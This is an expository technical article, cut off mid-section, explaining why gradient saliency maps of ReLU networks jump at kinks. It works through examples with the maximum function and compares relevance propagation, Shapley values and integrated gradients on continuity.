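# Discontinuous gradient-based explanations of piecewise-linear networks: why similar inputs can receive different saliency maps

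## Gradients, saliency maps and the kinks of ReLU networks

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a score for its part in that output. The list of scores is called the attribution. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, define an attribution method broadly, as any rule that takes a model and an input with d features and returns d numbers. When the input is an image, the features are pixels, and the scores can be displayed as a second image, called a saliency map, with one score per pixel.

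The attributions that take the least computation come from the gradient, the list of partial derivatives of the output with respect to each input feature. Two images that look alike, and that a network classifies in the same way with the same confidence, can get very different gradient maps. This long-standing problem has persisted despite many attempts to fix it, and *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, November 2026) still takes it as a starting point. In ReLU networks, part of the cause is simple enough to work out by hand.

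### The gradient as an explanation

A linear model shows what gradient scores mean. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, imagine a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years, C, from the sums x₁ and x₂ that the investor puts into two investments:

C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂

The partial derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so the gradient explanation is (1.05, 10). An extra dollar in the second investment brings in almost ten times as much as an extra dollar in the first. Suppose the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. Gradient×input multiplies each derivative by its input, which gives (105,000, 10,000). These scores add up to the predicted capital of $115,000, and the first investment now has the larger score.

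Both rankings are correct. The gradient is useful for deciding where to put the next dollar, and gradient×input for explaining where the $115,000 came from. In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) draw the same distinction for images, between what would make a picture more or less of a car and what makes it a car.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied the idea to deep image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. In a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight is a fair measure of its importance. A deep network has no single set of such weights, so they approximated the class score near a given image with a first-order Taylor expansion, a linear function whose weights are the partial derivatives at that image. To make the saliency map, they took the absolute value of each derivative and, for colour images,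 the largest of the three channel values at each pixel. Pixels are bright where a small change moves the score a lot.

A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so its gradient explanation is the same for every input. The linear approximation of a deep network is good only in some neighbourhood of the image, and the derivatives provide no information about how far that neighbourhood extends.

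### ReLU and its kink

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function max(0, z). It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A max unit outputs the largest of its inputs, and image networks often use max units to shrink a layer by keeping only the largest value in each small patch. Since max(a, b) = b + max(0, a − b), what is true of the bend in a ReLU also applies to a maximum.

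Take a network with two inputs and a single ReLU unit:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 3)

The line 2x₁ + x₂ = 3 cuts the plane in two. On one side the output is zero and so is the gradient, (0, 0). On the other side the output is 2x₁ + x₂ − 3 and the gradient is (2, 1). There is no third value. Here are two inputs on either side of the line:

| Input | Output | Gradient | Gradient×input |
|---|---|---|---|
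| (1, 0.99) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 1.01) | 0.01 | (2, 1) | (2, 1.01) |

If both inputs move closer to the point (1, 1), the two outputs close in on each other until the difference vanishes. The two gradients stay exactly as far apart as before. The line is a kink: a place where two affine pieces meet, so that the function has no gap but its gradient jumps. (An affine function is a weighted sum plus a constant.)

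A continuous function can have a discontinuous gradient. Continuity of the prediction therefore does not pass to the gradient explanation.

The derivative does not exist on the line itself, so software has to choose a value there. Simonyan and colleagues use zero for a ReLU whose input is exactly zero. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, allow either zero or one, provided the choice is consistent across the network. No choice removes the jump, because the jump is between the gradients on the two sides of the line. The absolute value in a saliency map hides the jump only when the gradient changes sign but not magnitude.

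Gradient×input scores can jump even when they add up to the output exactly. Montavon and colleagues point out that they always do so in a ReLU network without biases, because multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. (Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, attribute this property to linear models only, which is too strict.) In the second row of the table, the scores add up to 3.01 although the output is 0.01, and the difference is the unit's bias of −3. For the bias-free unit max(0, x₁ − x₂), the input (1.01, 1) has the scores 1.01 and −1, which add up to the output of 0.01. At (0.99, 1) both scores and the output are zero, so the output has changed by 0.01 and each score by about one.

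### Why a whole network is affine in pieces

A real network has many thousands of units arranged in layers, with each layer feeding the next. Like the single unit, it is piecewise linear, but it has more pieces. We can see this by listing, for a given input, which ReLU units are on (positive output) and which are off (zero output). This list is called the activation pattern.

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, spell out what follows once the pattern is fixed. A unit that is on passes its input through unchanged, which is multiplication by one, and a unit that is off multiplies by zero. So each layer of ReLUs acts as a diagonal matrix D of ones and zeros. For a network with two hidden layers, with weight matrices A and biases b, the output is

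f(x) = A₃D₂(A₂D₁(A₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

As long as the pattern stays the same, D₁ and D₂ are constant, so the whole expression is affine in x. Its gradient is the product A₃D₂A₂D₁A₁, which does not depend on x. Every input with this pattern therefore gets the same gradient explanation, however far apart the inputs are.

The set of inputs that share a pattern of on and off units is a linear region. Its borders are flat because, given the states of the earlier layers, the sign of an affine function of the input determines whether each unit is on or off. Each unit therefore contributes one linear inequality, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the region is a convex polyhedron. All this concerns the class score before softmax, the last step in most classifiers, which turns scores into probabilities. Softmax is smooth, so it curves the linear pieces a little but does not remove the kinks.

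Stargalla and colleagues found six conflicting definitions of "linear region" in use, and some published arguments contain slips because of this inconsistency. The definitions differ, for example, on whether two neighbouring activation patterns count as one region when they produce the same affine function. The definition by activation pattern counts them as two. This makes it easier to track which units are active, but the network's function may have no kink at a border between regions.

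Their worked example is a network with inputs x and y and two hidden layers of three units each, which computes max(−y, min(0, −x)). It has seven activation patterns but only three affine functions: 0, −x and −y. The first unit in the first layer switches on when x becomes positive. If y = 1 and x rises from −0.01 to 0.01, the unit switches on, the output falls from 0 to −0.01, and the gradient jumps from (0, 0) to (−1, 0). If y = −1, the same change in x switches the unit on, but later units cancel its effect and the gradient stays at (0, −1). Switching a unit is therefore necessary but not sufficient for the gradient to jump.

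How many regions a network has, and how close its typical inputs lie to a border, is another matter and one for measurement.

### Continuity and how to measure it

R(x) denotes the explanation of the prediction at input x. R is continuous if the change in the explanation shrinks to zero whenever the change in the input does. Montavon and colleagues propose continuity as a first requirement for any explanation method, at least where the prediction is itself continuous, so that nearly equivalent inputs have nearly equivalent explanations.

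Lee and colleagues stress that a stable gradient is different from the better-known stability of predictions, which fails when a slightly altered input, called an adversarial example, changes the prediction. A gradient is stable if it stays about the same near the input, whether it is large or small. A network with a large, constant gradient therefore has perfectly stable gradient explanations but may still be vulnerable to adversarial examples. In the one-unit network above, the gradient is unstable even though the prediction barely moves.

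Continuity is a yes-or-no property, whereas the Lipschitz constant measures how sharply an explanation can change. It is the largest ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input. A finite constant guarantees continuity, but a continuous function may not have one. The square root, for instance, is continuous at zero, yet its ratio grows without limit near zero. Sarpong and Commey accordingly list continuity and a finite Lipschitz constant as separate axioms for attribution methods, and report that the raw gradient satisfies neither in practice.

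For comparing methods, Montavon and colleagues propose the largest value, over all pairs of different inputs x and x′, of

‖R(x) − R(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖₂

The numerator is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of scores, and the denominator is the straight-line distance between the inputs. For the two inputs in the table, the scores differ by 2 + 1 = 3 and the distance is 0.02, so the ratio is 150. If the inputs are a hundred times closer but still on opposite sides of the line, the numerator is still 3 but the denominator is 0.0002, so the ratio is 15,000. The ratio has no upper bound, which is what it means for a jump to make the measure infinite. The corresponding ratio for the network's output never exceeds √5, or about 2.24, which is the length of the gradient (2, 1).

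Taking the maximum over all pairs is a strict test, and for some purposes the wrong one. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, see no reason why very distant inputs should have similar explanations, so they compare each input only with others in a small ball around it. They use the ratio to rank methods, but doubt that any particular value is ideal. Someone debugging a model may want the explanation to include every influence on the output, even the erratic ones, whereas someone trying to learn about the thing being modelled needs the influences that persist across neighbouring inputs.

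Later measures vary this method. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026), which studies explanations of a model's uncertainty, takes the ratio of relative changes. It makes 50 perturbed copies of each input, discards those for which the uncertainty changes noticeably, and keeps the largest ratio among the rest.

Every such experiment compares inputs that are some distance apart, so the ratio it measures is always finite. Only a proof can show that the ratio is unbounded. For a user, the difference between a large finite ratio and an infinite one often matters little. Suppose someone rounds off the kink in the one-unit network, so that the gradient changes gradually from (0, 0) to (2, 1) across a strip 0.001 wide. The explanation is now continuous, and its largest ratio is finite, though at least 3,000. The two inputs in the table lie on either side of the strip, so their gradients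 are unchanged. Rounding helps only someone who compares inputs closer together than the width of the strip.

The same caution applies to newer image models, most of which use smooth activations instead of ReLU. Myana and colleagues assume in their stability analysis that the gradient has a finite Lipschitz constant. This assumption fails at the kinks of a ReLU network such as ResNet101, one of the models they test. Where the assumption holds, the constant may still be very large, and they note that it is generally intractable to compute for deep networks.

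Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched close to a photograph of a dog for the image that maximised their ratio for the saliency map of a ResNet classifier. The image they found looks almost identical to the original. The network labels both as a bull mastiff, with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but the two saliency maps are strikingly different. The maps alone do not show whether the function has a kink between the two images or is smooth but very steep there.

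## The maximum of two numbers: equal predictions, opposite explanations

The maximum of two numbers, f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂), is one of the simplest functions with a kink. Montavon and colleagues use it, for positive inputs, to show how a continuous function can have discontinuous explanations. A single ReLU unit has a gradient of zero on one side of its kink, so its explanation appears or vanishes there. The gradient of the maximum has the same length on both sides and changes only in direction. Swapping two unequal numbers moves the input across the kink but leaves the output exactly the same.

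### Two inputs with the same output

Montavon and colleagues write the maximum as a small ReLU network:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, 0.5·max(0, x₁ − x₂) + 0.5·max(0, x₂ − x₁) + 0.5·max(0, x₁ + x₂))

At most one of the units for x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ is on, and together they contribute half the distance between the two numbers. The unit for x₁ + x₂ contributes half their sum. If x₁ is larger, the total is 0.5·(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5·(x₁ + x₂) = x₁, and if x₂ is larger, the total is x₂. Without the restriction to positive inputs, the network can fail to return the maximum. At (−1, −1), for example, every unit is off, so the network outputs 0 instead of −1.

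Now compare the inputs A = (1.01, 1.00) and B = (1.00, 1.01):

| Input | Output | Gradient | Gradient×input |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1.01, 1.00) | 1.01 | (1, 0) | (1.01, 0) |
| B = (1.00, 1.01) | 1.01 | (0, 1) | (0, 1.01) |

Each gradient is the sum of the weights contributed by the units that are on. At A these are 0.5·(1, −1) and 0.5·(1, 1), which add up to (1, 0), and at B they are 0.5·(−1, 1) and 0.5·(1, 1), which add up to (0, 1). Taking absolute values, or squaring the derivatives as Montavon and colleagues do to measure sensitivity, leaves both results unchanged. Because the network has no biases, the gradient×input scores add up exactly to the output, 1.01, at both points. Their sum therefore does not show that all of the credit has moved from x₁ to x₂.

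On the straight line from A to B, the output falls from 1.01 to 1.005 at the midpoint and rises back to 1.01. The gradient is (1, 0) before the midpoint and (0, 1) after it.

Montavon and colleagues' variation ratio is the change in the scores divided by the distance between the inputs. If the two numbers differ by h, the inputs (a + h, a) and (a, a + h) lie √2·h apart and the absolute differences between their gradients add up to 2, so the ratio is 2/(√2·h) = √2/h. This is about 141 for A and B, where h is 0.01, and about 1,414 when h is 0.001. It grows without bound as h approaches 0. For gradient×input, the ratio at A and B is about 143. The ratio for the output is at most 1, because the output never changes by more than the distance between the inputs.

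### The direction of the jump

The gradient can also jump when the two numbers are weighted sums of many features. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) consider max(w₁·x, w₂·x) in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, where w₁ and w₂ are lists of weights. Away from ties, the gradient is whichever list gives the larger sum, so a small change in the input near a tie can switch it from one list to the other. In a max-pooling layer, w₁ and w₂ typically describe the same visual pattern at two neighbouring places, so the explanation moves from one place to the other.

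A gradient cannot jump in just any direction, however. Suppose a function equals g₁·x + c₁ on one side of a flat border and g₂·x + c₂ on the other. Because the function is continuous, the two formulas must agree everywhere on the border. For any two border points p and q,

g₁·p + c₁ = g₂·p + c₂

g₁·q + c₁ = g₂·q + c₂

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one gives

(g₁ − g₂)·(p − q) = 0

Because p and q were arbitrary points on the border, p − q can point in any direction along it, so the jump g₁ − g₂ is perpendicular to the border. For the maximum, the border x₁ = x₂ runs in the direction (1, 1) and the jump is (1, −1), so their dot product is 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0.

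Because the function is continuous, the slopes along the kink must match on both sides, and only the slope across it can jump. The gradients at A and B give the same rate of change in the output when both numbers rise together, but different rates when the gap between the numbers changes. With d features, the gradients on the two sides of a kink match in d − 1 independent directions and differ in one.

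This helps little when reading a saliency map, because the map shows a score for each pixel, not each direction. A single direction in the space of images can involve every pixel. When the gradient jumps from w₁ to w₂, the score of every pixel whose weight differs between the two changes at once.

The derivation also gives the size of the jump at a ReLU unit inside a larger network. Near the border, the unit's input is an affine function v·x + c, and the network's output changes at a rate s with respect to the unit's output. Switching the unit on adds s·v to the gradient. The unit's output is zero at the kink, so it contributes nothing to the prediction there, but the jump can still be large if s or v is large. The total change in the gradient between two distant inputs is the sum of the jumps along the path between them. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) bounds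 the change along a path of constant output by an expression that depends only on the weights and the number of kinks crossed.

Satkiewicz and colleagues give another example, in which a jump disturbs an explanation whose main part is stable. They subtract one ReLU unit from another, where the subtracted unit has the same weights for some features and zeros for the rest. With three features, this could be

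s(x) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − max(0, x₃)

At (1, 1, 0.01) both units are on, the output is 2.00 and the gradient is (1, 1, 0). At (1, 1, −0.01) the subtracted unit is off, the output is 1.99 and the gradient is (1, 1, 1). The scores of x₁ and x₂ are the same at both points, but x₃ goes from irrelevant to as important as the others. The kink is the surface x₃ = 0, and the jump in the gradient, (0, 0, 1), is perpendicular to it.

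The distance |x₁ − x₂| is 0.01 at both A and B, but its gradient is (1, −1) at A and (−1, 1) at B. Increasing x₁ therefore raises the output at A and lowers it at B. The variation ratio is 2√2/h, or about 283, twice that of the maximum. An ordinary saliency map takes absolute values, so it would be (1, 1) at both inputs and hide the change of sign.

### The gradient at an exact tie

If x₁ and x₂ are equal, the maximum has no gradient. Raising x₁ raises the output at a rate of 1, while lowering x₁ leaves it unchanged. The maximum is convex, though, and convex functions have a substitute at such points. Royer, in *Optimization for ML*, a set of lecture slides, defines a subgradient of a convex function f at x as any vector g for which

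f(z) ≥ f(x) + g·(z − x) for every z

Geometrically, the plane with slope g touches the graph at x and never rises above it. At a smooth point, the gradient is the only subgradient. Where the two numbers are tied, the subgradients are the vectors (t, 1 − t) with t between 0 and 1. Their entries must add up to one because moving both numbers by the same amount moves the maximum by that amount. Neither entry can be negative because lowering one of the tied numbers doesn't change the maximum. Every vector that meets these conditions is a subgradient, since a weighted average of two numbers never exceeds the larger one. These vectors form a line segment from (0, 1) to (1, 0), whose endpoints are the gradients on either side of the kink.

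Software has to pick one vector. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients in neural networks, multiplies the derivatives of the individual operations. Its answer at the tie can depend both on the value the software assigns to ReLU′(0), the derivative of ReLU at zero, and on how the programmer wrote the maximum:

| Way of writing max(x₁, x₂) | With ReLU′(0) = 0 | With ReLU′(0) = 1 |
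|---|---|---|
| Montavon and colleagues' network | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| x₁ + max(0, x₂ − x₁) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

In the network of Montavon and colleagues, the two units at zero have opposite weights, so their contributions to the gradient cancel for any value of ReLU′(0). The shorter formulas have only one such unit each. Both compute the maximum correctly, but with the same setting of ReLU′(0), each gives all the credit to a different feature.

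According to its documentation, PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, handles these cases by using the subgradient of smallest length where an elementary operation is convex. For ReLU at zero, this gives 0. For the maximum as a single operation, it would give (0.5, 0.5), the shortest vector on the segment. But the rule does not apply to functions built from elementary operations, so x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂) still gets the gradient (0, 1).

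The answer may not even be a subgradient. Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, point out that one can replace ReLU(z) by

ReLU(z) + s·(ReLU(−z) − ReLU(z) + z)

for any number s. The bracket is zero for every z, so the function is unchanged. With ReLU′(0) = 0, however, backpropagation now gives a derivative of s at zero. Choosing s = 7 produces a derivative of 7, although every subgradient of ReLU at zero lies between 0 and 1.

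In exact arithmetic, a computation with random weights lands exactly on a kink with probability zero, and Bertoin and colleagues cite proofs that the value of ReLU′(0) then has no effect on training. To test this on a real computer, they trained two copies of a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The copies started with the same weights and received the same data in the same order, but one used ReLU′(0) = 0 and the other used ReLU′(0) = 1. The copies stayed identical until iteration 65, then abruptly diverged because the input to one hidden unit was exactly zero. The smallest inputs to the units in that layer were between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁸ in size, roughly the precision of 32-bit numbers, PyTorch's default.

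Bertoin and colleagues then drew 1,000 random sets of weights and ran all of MNIST through each, in small batches. With 16-bit numbers, every set of weights had at least one batch for which the value of ReLU′(0) changed the gradient. At 32 bits, 40% of the sets did, and at 64 bits none did. Only 0.05% of all batches were affected at 16 bits, and 0.0002% at 32 bits. In the affected batches at 32 bits, the median difference between the two gradients was 25 times the length of the gradient itself.

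These are the gradients used in training, taken with respect to the weights. The gradient with respect to the image is just as arbitrary when a unit's input is exactly zero. At 32-bit precision, such cases are so rare that few users will encounter one in a ReLU unit. Exact ties are more common in max units, because two identical patches of plain background produce identical numbers.

If x₁ and x₂ are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the probability of an exact tie is zero, but the probability that they differ by less than 0.01 is about 2%. In all those cases, changing one input by less than 0.01 can reverse the explanation.

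### What a discontinuous explanation costs its reader

People usually see one explanation at a time. Someone who sees only the scores for A will conclude that x₁ determined the output and x₂ had no part in it, while someone who sees only the scores for B will conclude the opposite. Neither could detect the discrepancy from the prediction, since the output is 1.01 in both cases.

Measurement error alone can switch the explanation from one input to the other. Suppose a risk score is the larger of two laboratory readings whose true values are 1.01 and 1.00, and each reading has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02. In about 36% of repeat measurements, the second reading will be higher and the explanation will switch to it, although the risk score will vary by only a few hundredths. A single saliency map does not show this instability, but averaging over many measurements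 would reveal it.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, describe a scenario in which a network classifies a pathology image as malignant and a doctor uses the saliency map to decide which part of the tissue to investigate or biopsy. If the map highlights a different part of a visually indistinguishable image, also classified as malignant, the doctor's decision would depend on a difference no one can see. Ghorbani and colleagues also see a security problem, because an attacker could deliberately alter an image to change which part the map highlights. Such an attack might be especially hard to detect because the predicted label stays the same.

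Their sketch of the cause closely resembles the maximum of two numbers. It has two input features and a boundary made of nearly straight pieces, and a small step past a bend turns the gradient from horizontal to vertical.

### Is the gradient simply right?

Ghorbani and colleagues themselves raise a serious objection to blaming the explanation when similar inputs receive different saliency maps. A saliency map measures the network's sensitivity to infinitesimal changes at one input. After a perturbation, the map correctly measures the sensitivity at a different input. If the two maps differ, it is because the network responds differently to small changes at the two inputs.

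This is true at A. Lowering x₁ by 0.001 lowers the output by 0.001, and lowering x₂ by 0.001 does not change it, which matches the gradient (1, 0).

Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, turn the objection into a theorem. They call scores s for a classifier C locally quantitatively faithful if, for a small change u in the input,

C(x + u) = C(x) + u·s + e(u)

where the error e(u) shrinks faster than u itself. They prove that for a differentiable classifier, the gradient is the only attribution that meets this condition. The proof looks at one point at a time, so it also applies to the maximum everywhere except at a tie. Suppose someone tried to avoid the jump by giving A the scores (0.5, 0.5). If x₁ falls by 0.001, these scores predict a fall of 0.0005 in the output, half the true one, and the error remains half the step however small the step is. At the tie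 itself no scores are faithful in this sense. Moving the numbers apart raises the output whichever of them goes up, and no single linear formula can reproduce that.

So anyone who wants a continuous explanation of the maximum has to give up exact local slopes near the kink. How much is lost depends on how far from the input those slopes stay accurate. The gradient at A is exact only while x₁ remains the larger number, and the nearest tie is 0.01/√2, or about 0.007, away. As an input approaches the kink, the neighborhood around it in which its gradient is exact shrinks to nothing. Potyka and colleagues note a similar effect in a classifier that becomes more confident the further its single input is from zero. The closer the input is to zero, the smaller the region in which a score can have the right sign.

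Potyka and colleagues also tested attribution methods on logistic regression, a simple classifier whose weights give the correct ranking of the features. The gradient's ranking had a rank correlation of 1 with the weights on all three datasets, while SHAP, a method based on game theory, reached only −0.07 to 0.27. This is weak evidence about kinks, because logistic regression has none and its gradient is the list of weights multiplied by a positive number, which guarantees a perfect score.

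They suspect that gradients are unstable mainly for discrete data, such as words or whole-number pixel values, where even a small step is a real jump, but the gradient of the maximum is unstable for continuous inputs too. They also argue that scores should have to be robust only if the model itself is robust. The maximum is very robust by the usual standard, because its output never changes by more than its input does. Exempting it would require counting a model as robust only if its gradient is also stable, so the condition would assume what is in dispute.

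A better reply to the objection is that the gradient answers a question the reader may not have asked. As with the two investments, "What would a tiny change do?" is different from "What produced this output?" *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) separates the two with a function of one variable:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, which correctly describes the effect of tiny changes in x. But a zero gradient is absurd as an explanation of why the output is 1 rather than 0, because x is the only input.

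At A, setting x₁ to zero lowers the output from 1.01 to 1.00, and setting x₂ to zero does not change it. Setting both to zero lowers it to 0. Each input is therefore an almost perfect substitute for the other, which is relevant to anyone asking what produced the 1.01, but the scores (1.01, 0) do not show this. Some methods that try to divide the output among the inputs also jump. On this function, integrated gradients with the baseline (0, 0) jump between A and B just as gradient×input does, while relevance propagation changes smoothly.

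Satkiewicz and colleagues raise the same complaint about max units in general: the explanation ignores a runner-up that was nearly as strong as the winner. They leave the network's predictions unchanged and soften only the backward pass, so the explanation becomes p₁w₁ + p₂w₂, where p₁ and p₂ add up to one and vary smoothly with the two competing sums. Each p can be read as the chance that its sum would win if the input varied a little. In a test on 1,000 photographs with ResNet50, a standard image classifier, a measure of how far explanations move under small perturbations fell from 0.95 to 0.12 when both the ReLU and the max units were softened. The resulting scores are no longer the gradient, so they fail Potyka and colleagues' test by design.

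Users need different things from an explanation. An engineer who wants to know how the network will respond to a small change in the input needs the gradient, including its jumps. A doctor deciding where to take a biopsy wants to know what the classification is based on, so an explanation that reverses between two indistinguishable images is defective for that purpose. Someone else may want to know how to change the network's decision. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) proves that no continuous attribution can always tell them.

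### Limits of the demand for continuity

Montavon and colleagues' demand applies only to continuous models. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* that if a model's output jumps at some input, the explanation must jump there too. Their proof requires the explanation to change by at least some fixed multiple of the change in the output, so that large changes in the prediction are explained.

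Suppose a model outputs 1 when x₁ > x₂ and 0 otherwise. Its output differs between A and B, so any explanation that meets the requirement of Sengupta and colleagues must differ too, however close the inputs are. But the maximum has the same output at A and B, so the requirement would allow identical explanations.

Continuity is also easy to achieve on its own. An explanation that assigns (0.5, 0.5) to every input is continuous, with a Lipschitz constant of zero, but it contains no information about any particular input. When Sengupta and colleagues tested a constant explanation, it scored 1.00, the maximum, on their index of stability over time, against 0.21 for gradient×input. They also built a linear model from the features that each method ranked highest. The model accounted for 87% of the variance in its target when it used the features from gradient×input, and none when it used those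 from the constant explanation.

Montavon and colleagues therefore pair continuity with a second requirement, selectivity, which means that the features with the most impact on the output should get high scores. They measure this by removing features in order of score, highest first, and recording how fast the output falls. At (5, 0.1), removing x₁ first takes the output from 5 to 0.1, while removing x₂ first leaves it at 5, so a selective explanation must clearly favour x₁. At A the order hardly matters, because the output after one removal is either 1.00 or 1.01. A continuous explanation can therefore score the two numbers almost equally near the tie, and increasingly favour the larger one as the gap widens, with almost no loss of selectivity.

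## The same maximum explained by relevance propagation, Shapley values and integrated gradients

Near a tie, gradient×input credits the whole output of the maximum to the larger number, so the credit jumps when the other number becomes larger. Montavon and colleagues introduced their small ReLU network for the maximum to show that layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) avoids this jump. LRP also works backwards from the output, but it passes on shares of the output instead of derivatives.

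### Relevance propagation step by step

LRP treats the network's output as a quantity of relevance and divides it among the units one layer down. It then divides each unit's share among the units below, layer by layer, until all the relevance has reached the inputs. The total stays the same at every layer, so the input scores add up to the output. Montavon and colleagues compare this to an electric current, which splits at each junction without changing its total.

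Conservation alone does not determine how a unit should divide its relevance, so LRP comes with a choice of rules. For the maximum, Montavon and colleagues apply the z⁺ rule, which divides relevance in proportion to positive contributions:

R_j = Σ_k (a_j·w_jk⁺ / Σ_i a_i·w_ik⁺)·R_k

Here a_j is the output of unit j, w_jk is its weight in unit k of the next layer, and w⁺ stands for the weight if it is positive and for zero otherwise. At A = (1.01, 1.00), the output of 1.01 travels down as follows:

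| Hidden unit | Output | Relevance | Passed to x₁ | Passed to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, x₁ − x₂) | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 |
| max(0, x₂ − x₁) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| max(0, x₁ + x₂) | 2.01 | 1.005 | 0.505 | 0.500 |
| Total | | 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The output unit adds up half of each hidden unit's output, so the relevance of each hidden unit is half its output. The unit for x₁ − x₂ has a positive weight only for x₁, which therefore gets all of its relevance. The unit for x₁ + x₂ divides its relevance in the ratio of x₁ to x₂. For any positive inputs with x₁ larger than x₂, this gives

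R₁ = (x₁ − x₂)/2 + x₁/2 = x₁ − x₂/2

R₂ = x₂/2

If x₂ is larger, the two formulas swap. When both numbers equal a, both versions give (a/2, a/2), so the scores are continuous at the tie. B = (1.00, 1.01) gets (0.50, 0.51). The scores for A and B differ by 0.02 in total and the inputs are √2·0.01 apart, so the variation ratio is √2 (about 1.41), compared with 143 for gradient×input. Moving A and B closer together does not change this ratio, and no pair of positive inputs has a larger one.

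The result depends on how each unit divides its relevance. Suppose it does so in proportion to all contributions, including negative ones. At A, the unit for x₁ − x₂ has an output of 0.01, made up of 1.01 from x₁ and −1.00 from x₂. The shares are 101 and −100, so the unit's relevance of 0.005 becomes 0.505 for x₁ and −0.500 for x₂. Adding the relevance from the unit for x₁ + x₂ gives (1.01, 0), which is gradient×input again. As the input approaches the kink, the relevance of the x₁ − x₂ unit shrinks to zero, but its shares grow in inverse proportion, so the relevance it passes to each input does not vanish.

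This signed rule reproduces gradient×input in any bias-free ReLU network. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) uses this connection to find where gradient×input stops conserving relevance in transformers.

Under the z⁺ rule, every share lies between 0 and 1. This makes the scores continuous in any ReLU network with non-negative inputs, no positive biases and a ReLU at the output. We can show this by working backwards from the output. Suppose a unit's relevance changes continuously. Its shares do too, except where the positive contributions to the unit add up to zero and the shares become 0/0. There the unit is off, because only a positive bias could switch it on, so its relevance is zero. Nearby, its relevance is close to zero, and so are the amounts it passes down, because each share is at most 1.

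The condition on the biases is necessary. The unit max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 1) has a relevance of about 1 near (0, 0). The scores jump there because all of this relevance goes to x₁ at (0.01, 0) and to x₂ at (0, 0.01). Montavon and colleagues recommend training networks with zero or negative biases, but someone explaining an existing network can't choose its biases.

LRP needs a separate rule for max units. The original rule gave all of a max unit's relevance to the winning input, which brings back the jump. Montavon and colleagues instead recommend dividing the relevance in proportion to the inputs, to keep the explanation continuous. For a single max unit at A, this produces scores of about (0.508, 0.502).

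The z⁺ rule also has a theoretical justification, called deep Taylor decomposition. For each unit, Montavon and colleagues shrink all the inputs with positive weights in the same proportion until they reach a root point, where the unit only just switches off. They then credit each input with its weight times the distance it moved. For the unit x₁ − x₂ at A, x₁ shrinks from 1.01 to 1.00 and x₂ does not change, so x₁ gets all the credit. For x₁ + x₂, both inputs shrink to zero.

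### Shapley values and finite differences

The Shapley value arrives at the same scores by a different route. It starts from a baseline, here (0, 0), switches the features to their actual values one at a time, and credits each feature with the change in the output when its turn comes. Since the credit depends on the order, it averages over all orders. With x₁ larger than x₂, the maximum has two:

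| Order | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ first | x₁ | 0 |
| x₂ first | x₁ − x₂ | x₂ |
| Average | x₁ − x₂/2 | x₂/2 |

The Shapley value is (0.51, 0.50) at A and (0.50, 0.51) at B, the same as with LRP. But the two methods disagree on the individual units. For max(0, x₁ − x₂) alone, the Shapley value at A is (0.51, −0.50), while the z⁺ rule gives (0.01, 0).

The Shapley value can't jump here because it is a weighted sum of four function values, f(0, 0), f(x₁, 0), f(0, x₂) and f(x₁, x₂), each of which changes continuously with the input. In general, an attribution inherits the function's continuity if it is a fixed weighted sum of finitely many function values, taken at points that move continuously with the input. It also inherits a finite Lipschitz constant. If the output never changes by more than L times the distance between inputs, the Shapley values of d features together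 change by at most 2dL times that distance. For the maximum, this bound gives a factor of 4, and the smallest factor that works is √2.

A derivative isn't such a combination, because it is a limit. Take the effect of lowering x₁ by a fixed step s:

(f(x₁, x₂) − f(x₁ − s, x₂)) / s

For s = 0.1, the quotient is 0.1 at A and 0 at B. For s = 0.001, it is 1 at A and still 0 at B. The quotient is continuous for every fixed step s, but its Lipschitz constant can be as large as 2/s. As s approaches 0, 2/s grows without bound and the quotient approaches a function with a jump.

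Calculating Shapley values exactly for d features generally takes 2ᵈ function values, and an image of 100 × 100 pixels, the example in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, has 10,000 features. In practice, people sample some of the feature orders at random. The scores remain continuous if every input uses the same sample, but drawing a new sample each time adds noise that can give even identical inputs different scores. The method also evaluates the network on mixtures of image and baseline that may be unlike anything it was trained on.

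### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Integrated gradients combine derivatives with a baseline. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, then multiplies each component by the distance that feature has moved:

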